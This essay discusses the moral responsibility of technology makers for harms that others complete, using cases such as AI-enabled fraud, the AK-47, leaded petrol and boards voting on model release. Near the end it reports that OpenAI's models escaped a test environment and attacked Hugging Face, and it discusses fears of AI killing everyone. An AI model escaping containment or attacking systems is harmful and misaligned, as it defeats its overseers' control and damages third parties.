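# Moral responsibility of technologists for downstream harms, and what it means for AI developers

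## What it takes to be responsible for a harm that others complete

People who make technology often contribute to harms that somebody else carries out. An engineer may design a drone that an army decides where to fly, or a programmer may write control software that a hospital technician runs at the wrong moment. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have long argued over how responsible the people who invented, funded, built or sold a technology are for such harms. The argument now covers artificial intelligence, where an investor, several companies and a customer can all contribute to the same harm. The central question is whether each of them is less responsible because the others took part. Part of the disagreement arises because "responsible" has several meanings, which an invented case helps to distinguish.

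An investor funds a developer, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model that can write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. A second company, the deployer, pays for access to the model and builds a chat product on it. A user has the product write a series of messages posing as a bank's security department. He sends them to a retired teacher and empties her savings account. Nobody at either company has heard of the user or the teacher, and the investor has never opened the product.

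### Five meanings of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for the teacher's loss can mean at least five different things. Many lists of these meanings are based on one by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts his list to AI systems.

Causal responsibility is the broadest meaning. People are causally responsible for the loss if something they did was a cause of it, and Porter and colleagues don't require it to be the only cause or the main one. They suggest the NESS test, which is short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The test starts with a set of conditions that were together enough to bring about the loss. Here, these are the user's plan, the chat product, the model underneath it, and the teacher's trust in her bank. A condition was a cause if the others would not have been enough without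 it. The chat product and the model both pass this test. The investor's money also passes when the test is applied to how the model came to exist. Everyone in the chain is therefore a cause of the loss. The model is too, since things and events can be causes just as people can.

With a bar this low, establishing that someone caused a harm settles little about whether they are to blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but that doesn't establish that they deserve blame for it. People infer blame from cause so easily that NHS England, in guidance cited by Porter and colleagues, advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all.

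A person is morally responsible for an outcome when they stand in a relation to it that makes praise, blame or a demand for an answer appropriate. Causing the outcome is not enough, since a very young child can do that without being morally responsible for it. Moral responsibility covers both answerability and blameworthiness, which are easy to confuse. A person is answerable if they owe others an explanation of what they did, whether or not they deserve blame, and blameworthy if they deserve blame for a wrong done without excuse. The teacher can fairly ask the deployer why its product wrote those messages for a stranger. If the deployer has a good reply, it was answerable but not blameworthy. Authors use different labels for roughly this distinction. Porter and colleagues, for example, use "attributability" where it is reasonable to ask for someone's reasons, and "accountability" where the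 person deserves resentment, punishment or a demand for an apology.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished. In common-law countries, a negligence claim has four parts: the company owed the teacher a duty of care, it breached the duty, the breach caused her loss, and the loss was of a kind the duty covered. These parts are much like the conditions for blame, but the law can also impose liability without blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed, even if the employer wasn't careless. A court could therefore order the deployer to compensate the teacher when nobody running the company deserves blame. Someone can also behave badly without being liable.

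Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair harm. Once the fraud comes to light, someone should close the user's account and someone should check whether the model will write such messages for the next person who asks. These duties may fall on people who did nothing wrong. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn has complained that his profession thinks too much about blame and too little about such duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) retells his example of a programmer who wrote code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. The programmer solved the puzzle as given and never considered that a patient might be lying underneath. A technician later lowered the device to tabletop height, and it crushed a patient who was still there. In Gotterbarn's view, the programmer had a duty to think about who might be in the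 way, whatever the law required.

A duty of this kind can also be badly designed. Porter and colleagues propose that a responsibility attached to someone's role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. If the deployer made one employee responsible for reading every conversation on the chat product, the employee could not keep up, and the duty would prevent almost no harm.

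### The conditions for blame

Philosophers disagree about exactly which conditions a person must meet to deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing gives three that most accounts share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care people expect of one another. *Gone with the Wind*, an article on contamination from genetically modified crops, also lists capacity, meaning the person had the means to act. Most of these requirements fall under four conditions: causal contribution, control, knowledge and wrongdoing.

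Control usually means that the person could have chosen not to contribute and was not under duress, but even this is disputed. In a 1969 paper, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who decides by himself to do something while another man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Critics have attacked the example and defenders have refined it. Frankfurt later drew from it the modest lesson that making an act unavoidable is different from bringing it about.

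The user meets all four conditions. He asked for the messages, sent them voluntarily, knew what they would do and broke one of the clearest moral rules. This would be in doubt only if, for example, a gang had threatened his family.

The deployer was a cause of the harm and had some control over it. It could have screened requests, limited how many messages one account produced, or suspended accounts that behaved oddly, although it could not have made the user honest. It presumably knew that fraudsters use chat products, but it knew nothing about this particular fraudster. Wrongdoing is the condition most in doubt, because it depends on how much care a company in the deployer's position owes to strangers, and a new industry has few settled standards for judging that.

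With the developer, the doubt extends to knowledge and control. The developer chose what to train, what to test and whom to supply, but it did not run the chat product or deal with its users. What it knew depends heavily on how specifically one describes the harm. It could certainly foresee that someone would use a general model to deceive people, but not the teacher's case. The knowledge condition usually requires that the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. It does not specify which description of them counts, so a defender and a critic of the developer can each pick the one that suits them. Machine learning makes foresight harder still because, as Porter and colleagues explain, these systems reach their goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which leaves their makers less certain than makers of ordinary software about what the systems will produce.

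There is some doubt about whether the investor meets each condition. The money was a cause by the NESS test, but a remote one, and some philosophers think blame should depend partly on how much a person contributed to the harm. The investor had the most control when deciding whether to invest and may have had little afterwards. Paying for general research is not obviously wrong. Pressing the developer to skip its safety tests would change this assessment, because it would be a further act with its own foreseeable results.

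Philosophers used to treat knowledge as an easier condition for moral responsibility than freedom, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, that has changed over the past twenty years or so. One difficulty is that there are different kinds of ignorance. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* distinguishes not knowing that an act will have a bad outcome from not knowing that the act is wrong. In both cases, ignorance is a plausible excuse for someone who did not know *and could not have known*. If the head of an energy company does not know that a strategy will release billions of tons of carbon dioxide, it matters a great deal how hard it would have been to find out. Similarly, a developer that never tested whether its model could be used for fraud cannot excuse itself simply by saying it did not know.

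What people could have known also changes over time. Decades ago a programmer released a computer worm, code that copies itself, on the internet as an experiment, and it spread much faster than he expected. The ethicist Batya Friedman asked whether he had been negligent, given how little anyone then knew about worms, but a programmer who did the same today would not have that excuse.

Someone who could not prevent a harm when it happened can still be to blame for it because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he was in control when he started drinking. Similarly, a deployer may be to blame for a fraud it could not stop if the reason is that it had never built a way to suspend accounts.

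### Justification and excuse

Someone who admits to contributing to a harm can still defend themselves. They can offer a justification, which is a claim that the act was right, or an excuse, which is a claim that the act was wrong but that they deserve less blame for it or none.

The developer offers the teacher a justification if it replies that releasing the model was right because the model does far more good than harm and the company had cut the risk of fraud as far as anyone could. If the justification holds, the developer has nothing to apologise for, though it may still owe her an explanation. The developer offers an excuse if it concedes that it should never have released that version, but adds that an outside tester had hidden the results that would have stopped the release. In making this excuse, the developer admits that the release wronged her.

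Excuses often come in degrees. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. One operator testified that the machine gave so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patient safety, that she had become used to them. She tended to ignore them, and she missed the sign that it was about to overdose a patient. Her testimony makes her mistake much easier to understand, though it doesn't justify ignoring the messages, and it directs some attention to whoever designed them.

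### Shared, diffused and evaded responsibility

When several people contribute to a harm, responsibility for it can be shared, diffused or evaded. It is shared when more than one of them is responsible. For example, a user is to blame for committing fraud, and the deployer is also to blame if it ignored a month of complaints about the user's account. Responsibility is diffused when each person feels, or is assigned, less of it because others are involved. The developer's staff may assume that the deployer screens requests, while the deployer's staff assume that the model refuses harmful ones, so neither group worries about misuse. It is evaded when someone escapes responsibility that they in fact bear, as when the deployer says that "the AI" wrote the fraudulent messages and no one brings up the complaints it ignored.

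Feelings of diffused responsibility are easy to find. The developers interviewed for *The Ethics of Electronic Tracking Devices in Dementia Care* felt strongly responsible for the quality of their own work, but less so for how others used the products, or when they doubted that they could influence their organisation's decisions. Such interviews show what people feel responsible for, which may differ from what they are responsible for. Calling responsibility "diffused" describes how it is felt or assigned and leaves open whether that feeling or assignment is correct, whereas saying that someone evaded responsibility implies that they had some.

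Evading blame can hurt someone besides the person harmed, because the blame may fall on another party instead. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who absorbs the blame for a wider failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. Porter and colleagues apply the idea to the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, they write, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. But she alone was held criminally liable, although investigators had documented engineering failures and a poor safety culture at the company.

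### Why technology strains the ordinary picture

We usually picture responsibility as involving one person, one act and a nearby result, as when someone throws a stone and breaks a window. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984, that modern technology no longer fits this picture. Traditional ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and near effects, while technology affects people who are far away or not yet born, and its effects accumulate.

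One difficulty in assigning responsibility is that many people may contribute to a harm. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the Therac-25 overdoses and found software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a badly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these alone might have killed nobody, and they concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011) use the title phrase for situations in which it is very hard, if not impossible, to reasonably hold any individual responsible.

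Distance also matters, because people who design an automated decision system decide in advance how it will treat applicants they will rarely see, perhaps years later. Computing also changes what people nearer the event believe they know. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, two other warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought its advanced Aegis defence system gave its crew information that they lacked.

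Another problem is uncertainty about effects. Users do things with a product that its designers never imagined. An alcohol lock, for example, keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, but some drivers defeated early versions with an air pump. A designer who had thought harder might have foreseen this, but van de Poel and Sand point out that people may be unable to discover some risks before they occur. Machines that act with little human direction make the problem worse because they may create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm but no human seems to meet the conditions for blame.

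## How far responsibility reaches when other people choose the use

In the fraud example, only the user wanted the teacher's money, and he used the two companies' product to take it. Many people who build technology think they aren't to blame in such cases, because they only made a tool and someone else misused it. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) describes this reasoning among contributors to open-source software, which anyone may copy, change and run. The free software movement defends the freedom to run a program for any purpose, even a harmful one, so these contributors leave the ethics to users, whom they often don't know. The attitude extends beyond volunteers. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute interviewed 27 people who work on AI, from data labellers to builders of finished products. They concluded that splitting the work between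 organisations makes it easy to disclaim responsibility for "downstream" uses, meaning what others do with a product after its release.

The reasoning behind this attitude, often known as the neutral-tool argument, has three premises:

1. The maker supplies only a capability, which can serve good or bad ends.
2. Someone else freely chooses to use it for harm.
3. When someone freely chooses to do harm, responsibility doesn't reach back past that choice to people who contributed earlier.

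If all three are true, the maker isn't responsible for the harm. Most of the dispute is about the third, which lawyers have debated for decades.

### Whether a free choice ends earlier people's responsibility

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a version of this premise in a 1959 book. They began with how people ordinarily pick out "the cause" of an event from all the conditions it needed. People blame a house fire on a short circuit, which is abnormal, or on a person who dropped a lighted cigarette, rather than on the oxygen in the air. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, explains that Hart and Honoré treated deliberate human choices as special. If one person creates a situation and another knowingly and freely exploits it to do harm, the causal connection to the first person normally ends there, even if the second person's choice was likely.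 On this view, a developer who expected fraud could still correctly say that the user alone caused the teacher's loss.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), Honoré gave a reason for tracing responsibility no further back than the last free choice. If outcomes belonged equally to everyone who made them possible, a student's success in an exam would be as much her parents', her teacher's and her doctor's as her own, and people would lose part of their sense of who they are. This is a good reason to think the student has a special claim to her result, but it doesn't show that her teacher has no claim. Most people would give the teacher some credit without taking any from the student.

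John Gardner raised a similar doubt in his draft for a later version of that entry, also called *Causation in the Law*. Suppose a burglar breaks into a house, and a police officer investigating the break-in steals the owner's wallet. Any explanation of the theft must include the officer, but Gardner found it hard to see why it should then leave out the burglar, whose break-in brought the officer there. He suggested that courts are partly deciding which risks the earlier person should bear. They rarely make people bear very unusual risks, such as theft by an investigating officer, but predictable wrongdoing is different. In an example he took from a leading English case, a government department sends young offenders on a seaside outing and they vandalise some yachts. The offenders chose to do it, but tort law can still hold the department responsible because the vandalism was predictable.

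The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought this was a matter of degree. The more expectable an act is, the less it breaks earlier contributors' connection to the harm, even if the act is voluntary. Antje du Bois-Pedain's *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), which develops his view, also considers how strong a push the second person needed. If a slight push was enough, his own character explains most of what he did, but if only a very strong one would have moved him, the act is partly attributable to whoever supplied it. When someone uses an AI model for fraud, the developer remains connected to the crime because fraud is highly expectable, but the connection is weaker because the fraudster needed little persuading. It would be much stronger if the model had talked a hesitant customer into committing a crime.

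American tort law can also blame the earlier person. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) cite an authoritative summary of that law, which says that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct, as when a man hands his car keys to a drunk. The Hong Kong legal guide CLIC says that a third party's intentional act doesn't normally protect someone from liability if their duty was specifically to guard against such acts.

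Even if Hart and Honoré were right about causation, that would not be enough to establish the neutral-tool argument. Honoré accepted, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that law and morality hold people responsible for helping others do harm or giving them the opportunity, whether or not we would say they caused it. So the developer may be to blame for carelessly giving the user the means, even if the user is "the cause" of the teacher's loss.

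### Intended harm, foreseen harm and the designer's job

People intend a harm if it is their goal or a means to their goal, and merely foresee it if they expect it as a side effect. An AI company that sells a chat product does not intend fraud that users commit with it, and this affects its responsibility. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, someone who intends a crime can be responsible even when it happens in a very unlikely way, because the intention alone was reason enough not to act. With unintended harm, it matters whether the person could have foreseen it, because a foreseeable harm gives them a reason to hold back or take more care.

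Foreseeing a harm doesn't always make the maker responsible for it. A company that sells millions of kitchen knives can be almost certain that somebody will stab someone with one. It is hardly to blame, since cooks need knives and no one knows how to make one that cuts only food. But foreseen harm does need a justification, which depends on the benefits, how bad the harm is and what precautions the maker could have taken. Checking for foreseeable misuse is therefore part of a designer's job. *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019) follows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum in holding people responsible for unintended harms that adequate precautions would have prevented.

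That still leaves open how specifically to describe the harm the maker should foresee. In one of Honoré's examples, someone wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. Whoever blocked the path seems responsible if she falls in, but if a passer-by throws her in, the passer-by seems responsible. It isn't obvious, though, whether being pushed is a different risk from falling. A sensible rule for designers is to describe the risk at a level where they can act on it. A developer can act, for example, on a prediction that people will ask for fake messages from banks.

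The other two premises of the neutral-tool argument are true of some products and false of others. Sometimes nobody makes a free choice to do harm. In one English case, the House of Lords decided that a drug supplier had not caused the death of the user who injected the drug, because the user had made a free and informed decision, but *Novus Actus and Beyond* calls this a strange description of an addict craving his next fix. Makers also often supply more than a bare capability, because they choose how the product will behave. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from what people wrote to it on Twitter. Malicious users soon taught it to publish hate speech. Those users were to blame, but Microsoft had decided that Tay would learn from strangers in public.

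### Designs that outlive their justification

A weapon is harder to call neutral, since its purpose is to kill people and destroy things. The philosopher John Forge argues in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) that even a designer with a good reason for making one faces a dilemma. Weapons research produces designs as well as weapons, and designs don't wear out. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a catapult that defenders used at the siege of Syracuse in 212 BCE. Forge imagines a researcher who designs a weapon because a wicked invader threatens her country. Once the danger has passed, anyone with the materials and skills can build the weapon for a war she would never have supported.

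The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that the Nazis would build one. By 1945 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and Szilard and others urged the American government to demonstrate the weapon on an uninhabited island. The government ignored them and used the bomb on two Japanese cities.

J might reply that she only performs calculations and hurts nobody. Forge answers with a "means principle", under which it is wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm unless the harm is justified. He doesn't think J can avoid the problem by working only on defensive or precise weapons. An aggressor can use missile defences to survive retaliation for its own attack, and a bomb that can hit a bridge while sparing the hospital beside it can also hit the hospital. Forge therefore agrees with people who call tools neutral that users decide what a weapon is for.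 Unlike them, he concludes that designers should be very reluctant to make weapons, because they can't control that decision.

Forge would allow weapons research only when a country faces an immediate threat. The researchers would keep the patent, license the design until the threat had passed, and then have the remaining weapons destroyed. He admits this may be utopian. The plan also wouldn't stop anyone from copying the weapon, which he suspects has happened with some AK-47s.

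The case of Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 in the Soviet Union just after the Second World War, is a good test of the argument. The Moscow Times' *Kalashnikov Repented Over AK-47 Deaths to Patriarch, Report Says* cites an estimate that 100 million of the world's 500 million firearms belong to the Kalashnikov family. In 2006 he told a newspaper that it distressed him when the guns killed peaceful people, but that he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented them to protect his country. Near the end of his life, that thought no longer seems to have reassured him. He wrote to Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, that his spiritual pain was "unbearable", and asked whether he was to blame for the deaths his rifle had caused.

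Reports differ on when Kalashnikov wrote the letter. WGBH's *Kalashnikov Suffered Remorse Over Rifle He Invented* (2014) dates it to May 2012, while HuffPost (2014) dates it to the April before his death, which would be 2013. The later date is more likely, because he gives his age as 93 and he was 92 in May 2012. His daughter believed that a priest had helped him, so it is hard to know how much of the wording is his own.

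Kirill answered with a version of the neutral-tool argument. According to Interfax's *Patriarch tells Kalashnikov he is not responsible for deaths of people killed* (2014), he wrote that responsibility lay with the "ill-intentioned people" who used the gun and not with its inventor. This seems right about the blame for most of those deaths, but Kirill's reason is too simple. Kalashnikov knew that his rifle would kill people, but he had a justification, since an invader had just devastated his country, and he could hardly have foreseen where the design would end up decades later. Someone who designed a similar rifle today and sold it to anyone who wanted it could not offer the same defence, even though other people would still freely choose to pull the trigger.

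Kirill's answer also leaves out answerability. Kalashnikov could owe people an account of what he had made without deserving blame for it. In *When AI Moves Downstream*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf discuss a similar idea, which the philosopher Trystan Goetze calls "moral entanglement". A programmer may feel shame and accountability for what her software did when others used it, much as a parent may for what a child did, without being directly to blame. This describes Kalashnikov's position better than guilt or innocence does.

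### Leaded petrol and culpable ignorance

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when someone could have found out and should have tried. The history of leaded petrol is one of the clearest examples. Drivers burned the fuel as its makers intended, so there was no misuse.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and in late 1922 the US Surgeon General asked about the danger to public health. Midgley replied that the company had given the question serious thought, though nobody had any experimental data. He said streets would probably contain too little lead to detect. A few weeks later he had to take time off because of lead poisoning, and sales began in February 1923.

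In 1924 workers making the compound began to die. Two General Motors workers died at Dayton, Ohio, and others died at a DuPont plant in New Jersey. That October, five men died after working with it at a Standard Oil plant, also in New Jersey, some after becoming delirious. Midgley responded by washing his hands in the fluid in front of reporters and inhaling its vapour for about a minute, and said he could do this every day without harm.

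Scientists outside the companies were more worried about the public. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, said at a conference the Surgeon General held that May that a company might control lead inside a factory, but nobody could control it across the whole country.

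Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the industry, replied that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it endangered the public. He thought they had no reason to stop before then. His position had some merit, because a society that banned every product somebody worried about would have few products. But lead accumulates slowly, so proof of harm could come only after millions of people had breathed it. In January 1926 a committee of experts reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban, but it had been able to study people for only a few months and recommended further research. For the next four decades, most of that research came from Kehoe's own laboratory, which the makers of leaded petrol funded. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that industry had raised the lead in ordinary people's bodies far above natural levels. The United States banned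 leaded petrol for road vehicles only in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

In 1925 nobody knew how badly small amounts of lead damage children's brains. But the companies knew that the compound had killed their workers, that they had no good data on public exposure, and that qualified people expected widespread poisoning. They also had other options. Midgley and his colleagues had shown that alcohol reduced knocking, although in 1925 he told chemists that nothing but the lead compound would work. These facts make the decision to start selling in 1923 very hard to excuse. The committee's report gave the companies a better excuse for continuing after 1926, but that excuse weakened as evidence accumulated and they kept demanding more.

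### Grading responsibility for downstream software

Software developers also have to decide how much to find out about later uses, and it would be unreasonable to expect the same of all of them. Wolf and colleagues suggest using features of the software to decide how much responsibility its developers have. They start from a method of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who traces responsibility back from an outcome through the network of people whose actions produced it, stopping at the inputs those people started with. Wolf and colleagues call this the Fixed History model because it treats earlier software as settled history and assigns its developers no responsibility. In their own Chained History model, responsibility can also be traced through the earlier software to the people who wrote it.

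Five features help decide which model fits. Developers have less responsibility if the software is close to the hardware, like a printer driver, or if it is general-purpose. They have more if it is risky, if it handles sensitive data, or if they have little control over its future users and know little about them. When Grodzinsky and colleagues applied these features to AI in 2023, they found that risk, data and lack of control all supported the Chained model. Only AI's generality counted against it, and they thought closeness to the hardware was irrelevant.

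How far a developer's responsibility reaches depends partly on how it releases a model. A hosted model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests to it. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with suitable equipment can run or change the model.

| Feature | Hosted model | Openly released weights |
|---|---|---|
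| Closeness to hardware | Far from it | Far from it |
| Risk | The developer can add safeguards after release | Users can remove safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies |
| Sensitive data | Training data and customers' conversations | Training data, plus whatever later users add |
| Control over users | Accounts, monitoring and suspension | Very little after release |
| Purpose | General | General, until someone adapts it |

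The two kinds of release differ most in how much control the developer keeps. Control is normally a condition for blame, yet Wolf and colleagues assign more responsibility to developers who have less of it. Their example is a professor who writes attack software to teach a cybersecurity class. She is more responsible for what strangers do with it if she posts it on an open website than if she reduces the chance of harm by keeping it inside the class. This makes sense because she had control when she decided to post the software. Similarly, a developer that releases a model's weights can't stop a fraudster from using them next year, but it could have tested the model for fraud before publishing it. Like a weapon design, the weights will remain available after the reasons for releasing them have gone.

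A developer that hosts its own system benefits from its control over that system only if it uses that control. Grodzinsky and colleagues say that a developer that doesn't try to limit downstream harm has failed ethically, and that their scheme is for cases without such clear failures.

The rule about general-purpose software is less convincing for AI. Wolf and colleagues point out that we learn almost nothing about an app's dangers from knowing that it uses a touch-screen driver. But a general AI model, unlike the driver, writes the fraudulent message itself, and its generality lets it help with many kinds of wrongdoing. One of their examples suggests how to amend the rule. They would not normally blame a maker of painting supplies for a racist sign, but they might blame the maker if one type of spray paint proved especially useful for large-scale graffiti and the maker did nothing to discourage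 that use.

The scheme doesn't specify how much each feature should count, so two people could apply it to the same release and disagree. It also tends to assign less responsibility to the original developer as the chain of later products gets longer. This is reasonable when each step makes the uses harder to predict, but less so when the developer already expected the harm.

### What AI developers say they foresee

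Some AI developers now say publicly that they foresee a risk of AI killing everyone. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that he said the teams building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI aligned with human intentions, agreed that he and others worried about this. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. In a longer version of the post, quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he added that Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.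 Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

People who say such things can't later claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. The neutral-tool argument wouldn't help them either, because in the scenario they describe the AI itself may do the harm, without any user choosing it. Hubinger's figure is one employee's judgement, and nobody can check it against past cases, but someone can be reckless without being certain. A driver who believes there is a one in ten chance that his brakes will fail does wrong if he takes a bus full of passengers down a mountain without a very good reason, even if the brakes hold. A developer who shares Hubinger's estimate would also need a very good reason to go ahead, and "trying its best" isn't enough, because a company can try its best at something it shouldn't be doing.

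These statements come from individuals, and other employees may think the risk is tiny. But if Marks is right about his senior colleagues, the people with the most control over the work are also the most worried about it.

Others, such as the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, doubt the forecasts themselves. Newport does not believe agents built on large language models can become superintelligent on their own or threaten humanity's existence. He thinks their abilities are more uneven than company announcements suggest, and that a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence may be driving the companies. In his view, the danger comes from a narrow class of systems that companies equip with hacking tools, exempt from ordinary safeguards, and leave running unsupervised for days. If he is right, Hubinger's estimate is far too high, and there may never be a catastrophe for anyone to be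 responsible for.

Newport's doubts give developers little excuse for smaller harms. He expects these systems to do a great deal of damage without superintelligence, and he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on them with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He may be underestimating the cost. But after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, no developer of similar systems can say it had no warning.

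## Whether each person's responsibility shrinks when more people take part

Even a developer that foresaw a harm can point out that it didn't act alone. Hundreds of engineers may have worked on the model, a board may have approved its release, and other companies may have resold it. This can make each of them seem responsible for only a small part of the harm.

Suppose a company's eleven directors must decide whether to release an AI model. The safety team tells them that the model can help people break into hospital computer systems, and that fixing this will take three months. All eleven vote to release it anyway. Criminals then use it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Each director might bear an eleventh of the responsibility, or all of it, or something in between. It also isn't obvious whether a 6 to 5 vote would have changed how much responsibility each director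 bears.

### Dividing a fixed sum

On the fixed-sum view, every outcome comes with a set amount of responsibility, divided among the people who brought it about. If one person bears more, the others bear less. People talk this way when they say that a manager "shifted" responsibility onto her staff. They divide credit the same way. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, describes the idea that if you and a friend together save 100 lives, you should get credit for 50.

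The view is attractive partly because some things connected with responsibility do have a fixed total. If the retired teacher lost £20,000 to the fraud, the people who compensate her should pay £20,000 between them, so each payment reduces what the others owe. Work can be divided too. If one engineer has tested a model properly, a second may not have to. But blame has no fixed total, so a burglar doesn't halve his guilt by bringing an accomplice.

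The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), attacked a version of the fixed-sum view that he called the "share-of-the-total" view. On this view, when several people produce a benefit together, each has produced an equal share of it, and each should make their own share as large as possible. Parfit imagined a hundred miners trapped in a shaft by rising water. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you joined the four, your share would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, so on this view you should join. But the ten people would then die, whereas all 110 would have lived if you had gone to them.

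Now suppose there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is still only 25, so on this view you should leave. But if you leave, the lift won't move and all hundred miners will die, so you should obviously stay. Each of the four rescuers can truthfully say that a hundred lives depended on her. Their claims add up to 400 lives, but they don't contradict each other because they are all about the same hundred people. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* makes the same point about a debater who wins by two judges to one. His victory depended on him and on each of the two judges who voted for him, so each of the three made the whole difference.

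Parfit's example of the miners shows that a person's share of the total is a bad guide to what to do, but not how to assign blame after a disaster. Someone could agree with Parfit about this case and still want to divide the blame for a patient's death equally among eleven people.

### Zimmerman's objection

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman addressed blame more directly in a 1985 paper, *Sharing Responsibility*. He accepted that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, but denied that anyone's responsibility is ever reduced simply because others are responsible too. Talk of "sharing" tends to suggest otherwise, because dividing something among more people leaves each with less.

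Suppose a factory owner dumps enough waste into a river to kill all the fish, and the owner of a second factory independently dumps the same amount on the same night. The second owner's dumping doesn't change what the first owner did, how deadly her waste was, or how much she knew about it. The fixed-sum view implies that a stranger's decision, which she may never hear about, has halved her responsibility, and that is very hard to believe.

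The case is less clear if each owner dumps only half of what it takes to kill the fish. Zimmerman thought that even this would make no difference. Every act depends on other conditions for its effects, such as there being fish in the river, and he saw no reason why it should matter that one of those conditions was another person's act. Some philosophers who also reject the fixed-sum view disagree, and think the first owner is less responsible because her waste did only part of the damage. This seems right to me as a matter of common sense, but her responsibility is reduced because she did less, not because someone else is also guilty. If the other half of the poison had come from a landslide, her contribution would have been just as small, and nobody else would have been to blame.

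Similarly, an engineer who improved the way the model formats dates contributed much less to the patient's death, and knew less, than a director who read the safety team's warning and voted for release. She deserves less blame than the director, or none, and would even if they were the company's only two employees. Her involvement doesn't reduce the director's blame, however many engineers like her the company employs.

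### When nobody's act made a difference

The directors have a better defence than the size of the group. Each can correctly say that the company would have released the model without his or her vote, because the other ten of the eleven votes would still have been a majority.

This defence relies on the legal but-for test, under which a person's act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when one person breaks one window, but it fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that there were more contributions than the outcome needed, so removing any one of them would change nothing. By this test, no individual director's vote caused the release, even though the votes together plainly did, since nothing else caused it.

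*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) discusses a real procedure with the same structure. In some American states, a prisoner on death row can be spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. Suppose both refuse, the state executes him, and DNA evidence later shows that he was innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have saved him alone. Jiang and Naumov count someone as responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did, so by their standard nobody is responsible for the execution.

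Their standard gives the opposite result for two factories that kill a river's fish only if both of them pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. Under this standard, people are therefore fully responsible when the harm needed both of them, and not responsible at all when either would have been enough. This definition may be useful for studying decision procedures, but as an account of blame it would excuse anyone whose accomplice would have completed the crime without them. Jiang and Naumov also mention another definition, under which the board and the governor would each be responsible because each did something that guaranteed the prisoner's death.

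The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s, handles these cases much better. It counts an act as a cause if the act is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened without it.

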